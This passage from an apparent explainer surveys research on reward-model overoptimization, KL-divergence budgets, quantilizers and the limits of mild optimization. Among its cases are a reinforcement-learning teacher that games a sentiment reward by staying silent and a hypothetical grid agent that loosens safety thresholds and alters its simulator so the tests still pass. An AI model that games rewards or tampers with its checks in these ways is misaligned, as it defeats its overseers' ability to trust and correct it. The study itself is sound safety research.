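| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate, so the best teams at financial analysis succeeded 63% of the time. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

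Records of what the agents did help explain the two extremes. A financial question often splits into parts, such as regulatory news, company filings and the effect on operations. A single agent went through its sources one after another and examined none of them deeply enough, while a team could give each part to a different agent. Crafting a stone wall in Minecraft takes three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. One centralized team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Only the third agent was necessary, and their messages to each other used up the budget.

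Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralized teams. They used the agents' logs to estimate these factors, which measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how often teams fail. Independent teams failed 63% of their tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% that single agents failed.

Another finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits the software results, but the evidence for a general threshold is thin. Teams gained more on office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, than on command-line tasks, where it succeeded 34% of the time. The statistical term that represents the threshold was also no longer reliable once the researchers accounted for results on the same benchmark not being independent. They tested only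 six benchmarks and used just 20 tasks on two of them.

Bigger teams spent much more of their effort on coordination. Single agents averaged about 7 turns of reasoning per task and hybrid teams about 44. The researchers project from the trend in their data that a team of ten would take about 157. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in smaller teams when the agents debated. A developer with more computing power could avoid some of this by giving every agent a full computing budget, so the experiment doesn't show what a thousand agents could do with unlimited money.

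A team of different models might be expected to do better than a team of copies because its members can contribute different skills. The gains so far are small. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on web searches, centralized teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams using only the strong model, and decentralized teams did 2 points better. Qian had four small models choose one of seven actions in each of 100 situations. The strongest model's choices carried 1.78 nats of information about the correct actions, out of a possible 1.92, and adding the best partner raised this to 1.87. A second copy of the same model added nothing because it made identical choices. Pooling all four models gave slower growth on new situations than using the strongest one alone.

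Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studies the same question in teams of AI agents that build websites, using a controlled study with a broad range of team sizes. Citing earlier research, it attributes the limits on larger teams to redundant work, too little diversity and the growing effort of coordination. The first two are the problem of the cooks with the same recipes. The cooks' arithmetic leaves out coordination, because the bits measure only how good the soup was, not how long the cooks spent coordinating.

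## What happens when more optimization is applied to a flawed reward?

The cooks with 1,024 recipes could taste each soup and know how good it was. Developers of language models usually can't have people judge every answer, because it is too expensive. Instead they collect a limited number of human judgments, train a *reward model* to predict them, and optimize the language model to get high predicted scores. The reward model is a proxy, and it makes mistakes. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

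Garrabrant's examples with random numbers suggest that strong search will exploit mistakes that weak search misses. To test this on language models, researchers have to optimize against the same flawed reward by different amounts, so they need a unit of optimization.

### A stand-in for human judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

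The researchers optimized against the proxy score in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained with the proxy score as its reward. The researchers measured the amount of optimization as the KL divergence of the new distribution of answers from the original one.

One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that best-of-n kept:

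| Answers drawn | Answer kept | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy gave the tornado a much higher score than the sponge. The gold model is imperfect too, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. Gold scores for a single question vary erratically like this, but the average over many questions changes smoothly. It rises, levels off and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern in ordinary training runs, where the reward keeps climbing while outside evaluations peak and then decline.

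Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for each method. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence in nats, and R for the average gold score, set to zero for the original model. Then

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. In both curves, α sets how much the model gains as it starts to move, and β sets how quickly the proxy's mistakes reduce that gain.

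The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5 (d² = 6.25 nats), or about 1,400 draws. At 25 nats, or roughly 200 billion draws, the model would be no better than when it started.

The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently, because log d grows more slowly than d. It is infinitely steep at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near that point, but they kept it because a version without this problem made worse predictions.

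The evidence for the best-of-n curve is unusually good because Gao and colleagues chose its form after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it still fit when they tested it on up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues also explain why two constants are needed. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy can then be expected to be only 1 point above average on the gold score, because the other point comes from noise. This noise reduces the gain but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which fits this explanation.

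### Best-of-1,000 in three currencies

Best-of-n is simple enough to compare units on. Suppose a program keeps the best of 1,000 answers by proxy score. There are at least three ways to count how much optimization this is:

- *Number of draws.* The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is 9.97 bits.
- *KL divergence.* The standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 5.91 nats, or 8.52 bits.
- *Yudkowsky's formula.* The expected score is 10.80 bits.

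The KL figure is lower than the number of draws suggests because the best of 1,000 answers falls outside the top thousandth of the model's possible answers about 37% of the time. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n × F^(n−1), where F is the share of possible answers that score no higher than that answer. With 1,000 draws, the very best answer becomes 1,000 times as likely, but an answer at the edge of the top thousandth becomes only 368 times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this multiplier over the answers the program keeps gives the KL formula.

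The third figure comes from applying the formula in *Measuring Optimization Power* to each answer the program might keep and averaging the results. The share of possible answers at least as good as the best of 1,000 is 1/1,001 on average. But sometimes the best answer happens to be in the top 100,000th, which scores at least 16.6 bits, and these cases raise the average number of bits. The average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, the harmonic number of 1,000, which is 7.49 nats, or 10.80 bits.

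| Answers drawn | Number of draws, in bits | KL divergence | Yudkowsky's formula, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.02 | 4.23 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 | 10.80 |
| 60,000 | 15.87 | 14.43 | 16.71 |

All three measures give the same ranking, and for large n each doubling of the draws adds about one bit by all three. But the ratios differ. Best-of-1,000 is 3.0 times as much optimization as best-of-10 by the logarithm of the number of draws, 4.2 times by KL divergence and 2.6 times by Yudkowsky's formula. Part of the reason is that Yudkowsky's formula gives 1.44 bits to a single random answer. Subtracting this from both scores raises its ratio to 3.4, which still matches neither of the others.

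These figures measure optimization toward a high proxy score. If the answers were ranked by gold score instead, Yudkowsky's formula would usually give fewer bits for the same choice. If the proxy were pure noise, it would give only 1.44 bits, the same as for a random answer. The KL divergence would still be 8.52 bits, because it does not depend on the goal.

As with the room-tidying robot, the KL figure depends on the order of the two distributions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the formula for n draws as n − 1 − log n when the original distribution comes first. For 1,000 draws, this is about 1,431 bits instead of 8.52.

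Even with the usual order, log n − (n − 1)/n is exact only if no two draws can tie, which requires that no single answer has positive probability. Text doesn't meet this condition, because a language model can write the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as an equality.

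Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that probability is one in a billion, the error for best-of-1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. The probability could easily be that low for a long essay, but not for a yes-or-no question.

The formula's error can be very large. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one is better. After a few draws the program almost always has the better answer, and the true KL divergence cannot exceed 1 bit. The formula still gives 8.52 bits at 1,000 draws and keeps rising with more draws. Yudkowsky's formula also gives 1 bit here, which seems right, since nearly all of the 1,000 draws were wasted.

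Gao and colleagues used this formula to calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n. If the formula's value was too high, best-of-n reached its results with even less KL divergence than they reported, which would widen the difference they found between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

### The same KL divergence, different results

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to start damaging it. KL divergence therefore doesn't measure the amount of optimization, because if it did, the two methods would do about as much good and harm at the same KL divergence.

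OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from earlier in 2022, described KL divergence as measuring "how much optimization we have done". In tasks such as summarization, its researchers could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats. But the post also noted that "not all nats are equal", because best-of-n gets more improvement from each nat than reinforcement learning does when the total is small.

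The methods differ because best-of-n only selects among answers that the original model writes. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, with each step building on the last, and its KL divergence from the original model grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the reward. For example, if the model starts using British spelling, its KL divergence rises, but neither score has to change. But a small, well-targeted change can greatly change a model's behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

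Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different optimization algorithms". They still recommend it for comparisons within one method, where it produced clean trends. When they optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, the gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger model started out better and gained less, but didn't overoptimize more than the smaller one. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about larger models.

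KL divergence can therefore rank different amounts of optimization when the method and goal are the same. It became misleading when the method changed, even though the language model, proxy and gold standard stayed the same.

Optimization can also be measured by the proxy score itself, which both methods are used to raise. The two methods look much more alike on this measure, though reinforcement learning begins with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and reaches a higher gold peak. However, a reward model's scores, like utilities, have no natural zero or unit, so Gao and colleagues had to shift and rescale them before comparing proxies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns against comparing gaps between proxy and true scores across unrelated benchmarks without such calibration.

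Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Later theorems address when limiting KL divergence can protect the true objective.

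KL divergence also doesn't add up in a simple way. Developers can reduce overoptimization by periodically collecting new human judgments and retraining the reward model. To estimate the benefit, Gao and colleagues assumed that d adds up across the rounds, because this fitted how KL divergence grew in training. If two rounds have a KL divergence of 4 nats each, each has d = 2, so together they have d = 4, which corresponds to 16 nats rather than 8. By contrast, when two robots tidy independent rooms, their KL divergences add up. If d does add up across rounds, splitting the same total d into k rounds raises the final gold score by β × d × log k.

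### Training without a reward model

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. This leaves no reward model to exploit, but it may not prevent overoptimization. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), for example, developers train the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied how far each model could move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, and asked GPT-4 whether its summaries were better than human ones. As KL divergence increased, the share of wins rose and then fell. Models that were free to move a long way did best after seeing only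 a quarter of the training data.

This happens because preference data leave much of a model's behavior undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues imagine a prompt with three possible answers. One judge prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. A model that always gives the third answer satisfies the training objective as well as one that splits its answers evenly between the first two. Real training data cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so a model can drift toward answers that no judge has seen without worsening its training score.

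Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores. A quadratic curve in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact formula. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergence and began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly got worse at all. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' finding about model size, because in DPO the language model also acts as the reward model, so a larger one may have learned the preferences better.

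### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more data were harder to exploit, but they didn't find a neat formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The largest gain in true reward should grow roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, in nats.

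In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and only a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. They prove two limits on the gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2K)

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × log(1 + 2pM))

The limit from K is close to what best-of-n achieves when it selects by true reward. For 1,000 draws, K is 5.91 and the limit is 3.44σ, while the best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages 3.24σ above the mean.

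The limit from M arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. Suppose a developer has 300,000 comparisons and one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt. The data then cover at most about 600 relevant answers, and the limits from M and K are equal at 6.4 nats, or about 1,600 draws. Beyond that point, allowing more optimization can't raise the limit without more data.

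To test the effect of M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on those comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers. They found the n at which best-of-n had the highest average gold score, then checked how that n grew with M.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is partly because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so the two curves have similar shapes over that range. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M when the labels had no errors. When Aouad and colleagues made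 the labels noisy, changing about a third of them, the fit dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%. This is still a good fit, but it is below the 97% to 99% in their summary of the results.

In these results, the safe amount of optimization depends on how much the developer knows about what people want. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in step with log(pM). Under that rule, ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats, or about ten times as many draws in best-of-n. So 6 nats could be too many with a small dataset and too few with a large one.

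The theory explains why the gain in true reward is limited, but not why true reward falls after its peak. The proofs use a proxy that is the best possible estimate of each answer's true reward given the data. For any method of choosing answers, this proxy's average score equals the average true reward, so optimizing harder against it never lowers the average true reward. Trained reward models are less accurate, and the fall has to come from their additional errors, which the formula leaves out.

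Aouad and colleagues also tested exponential tilting, which is the Boltzmann optimizer from the railway example applied to proxy scores. It gave nearly the same results as best-of-n. But they did no reinforcement learning, and both methods only reweight answers that the original model already writes. The σ × √(2K) limit applies to reinforcement learning too, but a model trained that way may fall far short of it, because some of its KL divergence comes from changes that have nothing to do with the reward. A developer therefore can't apply a budget in nats that worked for best-of-n to a reinforcement learning run.

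## Can a system be kept safe by limiting how much it optimizes?

If optimizing a flawed target too much does harm, a developer can try to stop early. Researchers call this approach *mild optimization*, which means designing a system to improve outcomes without pushing its target to the extreme.

Giving the system a modest goal isn't enough. Suppose someone asks a robot for one cup of tea. If the robot maximizes the probability of having made the tea, it can always raise that probability slightly by checking the cup again, making a spare, or locking the door so that nobody can interrupt. A *satisficer* accepts any plan above some threshold, but MIRI's *New paper* (2015) points out that it might build a maximizer, because that is a very effective way to get a good enough result.

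The designer therefore has to limit how hard the system searches, and that limit has to be stated in some unit. Two limits that look equal can give very different protection if their units differ.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, published a design called the *quantilizer* in 2016. It starts with a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The system ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks an action from that fraction at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the trusted distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer that chooses only among actions the trusted distribution includes.

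Taylor's guarantee concerns harms that the utility function leaves out. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which can't be negative, and let D(a) be the action's probability under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer gives each action a probability of at most D(a) ÷ q. Multiplying by the cost and adding up all the actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1 ÷ q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

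A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of a trusted distribution's actions has at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution itself, and one that samples from the top 1% has at most 100 times. The proof doesn't depend on the utility function, so the limit holds however badly someone has written it.

With q = 1/1000, the quantilizer's KL divergence from the trusted distribution is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. If a person would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer causes it at most one time in a thousand. Best-of-1,000 has the same guarantee, because it makes no answer more than 1,000 times as likely. As *When to use quantilization* explains, Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the highest expected utility of any method that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

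The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution. If people cause the disaster once in 500 times, a limit of 1,000 times that rate has no effect. The distribution also has to contain useful actions. If only one human action in a billion would solve the problem, q has to be about a billionth, and then a one-in-a-million disaster could become certain. MIRI adds that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Then even the trusted distribution has a large expected loss, measured from the best outcome, and multiplying it by 1,000 gives a useless bound.

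Limiting each choice separately can also fail when a system makes several choices. Suppose a disaster takes two unusual steps, and a person takes each step one time in a thousand, independently of the other. A person then causes the disaster one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 1/1000 that chooses each step separately could take both steps every time, because each might fall in the top thousandth of its options. The limits multiply, so two choices at 10 bits each allow 20 bits, enough to make a one-in-a-million disaster certain. The designer can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, but then needs a trusted distribution of whole plans.

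Nobody seems to have a standard way to build such a system either. A comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls training quantilizers an open problem.

### The same budget in four units

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually add a KL penalty instead of capping probabilities. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves that if the penalty is β times the KL divergence, the theoretical optimum is the Boltzmann optimizer from the railway example with k = 1/β.

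Under a penalty on KL divergence, an answer with a very high reward can become billions of times as likely. The penalty restricts only the average logarithm of the factor by which probabilities change, so a system can stay within its limit by raising a few probabilities enormously and leaving the rest almost unchanged.

We can compare units by measuring the quantilizer with q = 1/1000 in each one, then asking what another system could do within the same limit. Besides the largest multiplier and KL divergence, two other units are common. *Chi-squared divergence* is the average, over the baseline distribution, of the squared difference between each outcome's multiplier and 1. *Total variation distance* is the largest change in the probability of any event.

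| Unit | Score of the quantilizer | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million disaster on that budget |
|---|---|---|
| Largest multiplier | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 999 | 3.2% |
| KL divergence | 9.97 bits | 55% |
| Total variation distance | 0.999 | 99.9% |

The quantilizer causes the disaster with probability at most 0.1%, but a KL budget set to the same 9.97 bits would allow a system that causes it more than half the time.

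The chi-squared figure comes from a general inequality. An optimizer can raise the expected cost by at most the standard deviation of the cost under the baseline times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. For a one-in-a-million disaster, the standard deviation is about 0.001. If the chi-squared divergence is 999, its square root is about 31.6, so the disaster's probability can rise by at most about 0.032.

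### Rare answers with enormous scores

A KL budget can fail even when it is close to zero. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as the true value of an answer plus an error, and prove that whether the budget fails depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rarer more slowly than they would on any exponential curve. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, unlike a bell curve.

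Suppose a reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. The average error is then 1.5. Now suppose a system answers normally most of the time but picks an answer with an error above t with probability 100/t. The average error rises to about 150 whatever t is, but the divergences change a great deal:

| t | Chance of such an error originally | Chance for the new system | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
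|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 10% | 2.5 bits | 10⁷ |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.01% | 0.0045 bits | 10¹⁰ |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10²⁷ | 0.00001% | 0.0000065 bits | 10¹³ |

The KL divergence falls toward zero while the chi-squared divergence grows without limit. In the bottom row, the new system gives the original's answers all but one time in ten million, so it is no more useful, although its proxy score has gone up about a hundredfold. If the errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, raising the average by 100 would require a KL divergence of at least 5,000 nats.

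Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but their theorem predicts no real gain rather than a disaster. It also proves only that such systems exist within the budget, not that training would find one. That depends on how the training works, and the researchers think it more likely that the KL divergence and the reward would both grow.

A cap on multipliers works better here, since a quantilizer with q = 1/1000 would average an error of only about 15. However, Kwa and colleagues studied a system that, like a quantilizer, picks at random from all answers with a proxy score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to its original level as the threshold rises, because a huge score is much more likely to come from an ordinary answer with a huge error than from an excellent answer. In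 that case the cap still keeps disasters rare, but the system gains nothing from optimizing.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using one model with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Meta's Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves, though Starling's for random sequences was ambiguous.

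They also used an automated attack to search for sequences that Starling would rate very highly. If Llama wrote the best of these 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be 13.35 nats and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. That is a very small gain for so much divergence, so the attack didn't find the enormous errors at low divergence that the theorem requires. But the search covered almost none of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

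These results are somewhat reassuring about two small reward models, but they make the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured harder to explain. If errors have light tails and are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty should increase true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value. They give an example in which the errors average zero for every kind of answer but are large only for mediocre ones. A very high proxy score then almost always belongs to a mediocre answer, so strong optimization produces answers no better than average.

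Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can create a new flaw. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent that would have no reason to avoid an enormous loss if its reward stopped counting gains and losses beyond a certain size.

### Actions and the states they lead to

A designer also has to decide whether the budget limits the total divergence or the average per decision. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions on a journey, and the first is a choice between two roads that the trusted policy takes equally often. An agent that always takes the left road, and otherwise follows the trusted policy, has a KL divergence of 1 bit over the whole journey. That averages to 0.001 bits per decision, which looks negligible, but in half of its journeys the agent takes a different road from the one the trusted policy would have taken.

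Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found such KL penalties on actions could be ineffective, and proposed limiting how far the distribution of visited states moves instead. This constrains the agent that changes roads. But Kwa and colleagues object that a KL limit is weak for states too, because an agent can stay within it by visiting a few states with enormous proxy rewards very rarely. A limit on states therefore also needs a suitable measure. Chi-squared divergence works when the harm has a finite standard deviation under the trusted policy. If the standard deviation is infinite, the inequality gives no bound, and only a cap on the multipliers still works.

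### Limits relative to an imitation

Nobody can write down the probability that a trusted person would take each possible action, so in practice developers instead use a model trained to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this substitution can make a KL limit almost useless.

One problem is that KL divergence doesn't work like distance. Suppose people never do some terrible thing, and an imitation of them does it one time in a thousand. A system that behaves exactly like the imitation has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the people.

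An ideal imitator would also remain uncertain about what people would do in new situations. Cohen and colleagues model it as a predictor that considers every possible computer program for human behaviour and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that imitates people, there is another that does the same until some event first occurs, then pursues maximum reward. If the switch takes 200 extra bits of code, the second program has at least 2⁻²⁰⁰ of the first's weight. Data from before the event cannot reduce that fraction, because the two programs make identical predictions until then.

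A system with a KL budget of a little over 200 bits for its whole lifetime can therefore wait for the event and switch permanently. The switch uses up KL budget only once, however long the system goes on maximizing. The code can be short because a goal such as "add up the rewards" is simple to describe, even if nobody would behave that way. More training data helps very little. It makes simple events that have never happened harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one left grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

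Capping the multiplier at 1,000 over the whole lifetime would work much better, since a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ could then rise to only about 2⁻¹⁹⁰. If the cap applied to each choice separately, however, about 20 choices could add up to the full 200 bits.

Limiting a system's total variation distance from its base model works less well than limiting its KL divergence, even if the base model imitates people perfectly. Cohen and colleagues prove that a system under a total variation limit raises the probability only of the actions that maximize its reward. If the limit is 1%, the system can take the most extreme action available 1% of the time, even if no person would ever take it. A finite KL limit at least rules out any action that has zero probability under the base model.

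Cohen and colleagues tested part of the theory on Mixtral, a language model from 2023. Mixtral played a student, and a second copy, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher's reward was another program's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student's replies sounded. Developers usually apply a fixed penalty for each unit of KL divergence, but once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it. A higher penalty stopped it from learning at all. They therefore built a network whose total KL divergence over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats.

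With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student's replies were then empty too, and each counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns, after which silence was the natural continuation and used almost none. It also switched to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, it managed this only some of the time.

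GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of cases and to the 10-nat teacher's in 85%. The total budget mattered more than the budget per token. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the silences were at least as frequent, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in one of every 22,000 real conversations, so the trained teacher had probably moved further from real people than from the model that imitates them. The experiment supports their claim that reinforcement learning can redirect an imitator to a simple behaviour with only a small one-off increase in its divergence from the original imitator. It doesn't test their claim that reward-maximizing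 behaviour in general is simple to describe, and they say current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses about people assigns to it, instead of averaging over the hypotheses. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a KL budget measured from this cautious imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the people. The requests for help also become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

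### How much a safe goal has to contain

All these limits are meant to make up for a flawed goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how good a goal would have to be for an unlimited optimizer to be safe. It considers "consequentialist" rewards, which depend only on outcomes and not on the actions themselves.

Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold between two reference points. The first is the value of the best behaviour that contains no information about the world or about what people want. A robot with random settings, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value of the world after a very capable agent has maximized an arbitrary reward. They expect this to be far lower because the agent would rearrange everything.

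In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe at random, and only some outcomes are attainable. The designer writes the proxy reward without knowing which ones. The agent then finds out and picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is attainable. We can imagine sorting the outcomes at random into a thousand groups, only one of which will turn out to be within reach. For the agent to be safe, the highest-rated outcome has to be safe in most of the groups, and the designer has to supply information about each of them. In the general version,

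bits of information about the true reward in a safe proxy ≥ B ÷ A

where A is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the ways the world might be. B is the KL divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold and another with a probability slightly above the value of maximizing an arbitrary reward. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, B is about 4 bits. If A is one in a billion, a safe proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte.

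Half a gigabyte is feasible, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far larger. In their example, a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software, and an outcome is the complete record of everything that happens afterwards. Specifying one safe record might take terabytes, and any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them.

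They also describe how such an agent might go wrong. It earns reward for having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid this once someone noticed it, but there are too many possible failures to forbid them all in advance.

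Under the theorem, a proxy can be wrong about many outcomes and still be safe if the attainable outcomes it rates highest are acceptable. But it must contain a great deal of correct information, and how much depends on some strong assumptions. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about another. It also assumes that the agent knows the world perfectly and that the reward never changes after the designer has written it.

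Marklund and colleagues partly relax the first assumption by sorting outcomes into categories that share the same true reward. They argue that this barely helps, because outcomes in the same category are probably attainable or unattainable together. That seems doubtful for broad categories. A capable agent can almost always bring about some outcome in which the lights stay on, even if it can't bring about any particular one. If people's values divide outcomes mainly into broad categories, A is close to 1 and the requirement almost disappears, but it could be as large as Marklund and colleagues expect if those values depend on fine details.

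### A limit that beats doing nothing

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". They use a parameter λ for optimization pressure. The system chooses its behaviour to maximize

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the default behaviour

where the default is a random choice among the best uninformed behaviours. When λ is zero, the system follows the default. The theorem states that even if the proxy may contain only a tiny amount of information about the true reward, some proxy and some λ above zero give a better result on average than the default. The only condition is that the default behaviours must sometimes differ in how good they turn out to be.

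A little optimization helps whenever the proxy and the true reward tend to rise together across the default behaviours. At λ = 0, the true reward improves at a rate equal to their covariance. In the railway example, the covariance between the agent's ratings and people's ratings is −0.01, because the agent rates the crash highest. People's average rating therefore falls as soon as k rises above zero, and no amount of optimization raises it above its starting value. If the agent rated the crash 0.9 instead of 1.0, the covariance would be slightly positive. People's average rating would then rise from 0.500 to about 0.501 near k = 0.75 and fall below 0.5 by k = 2.

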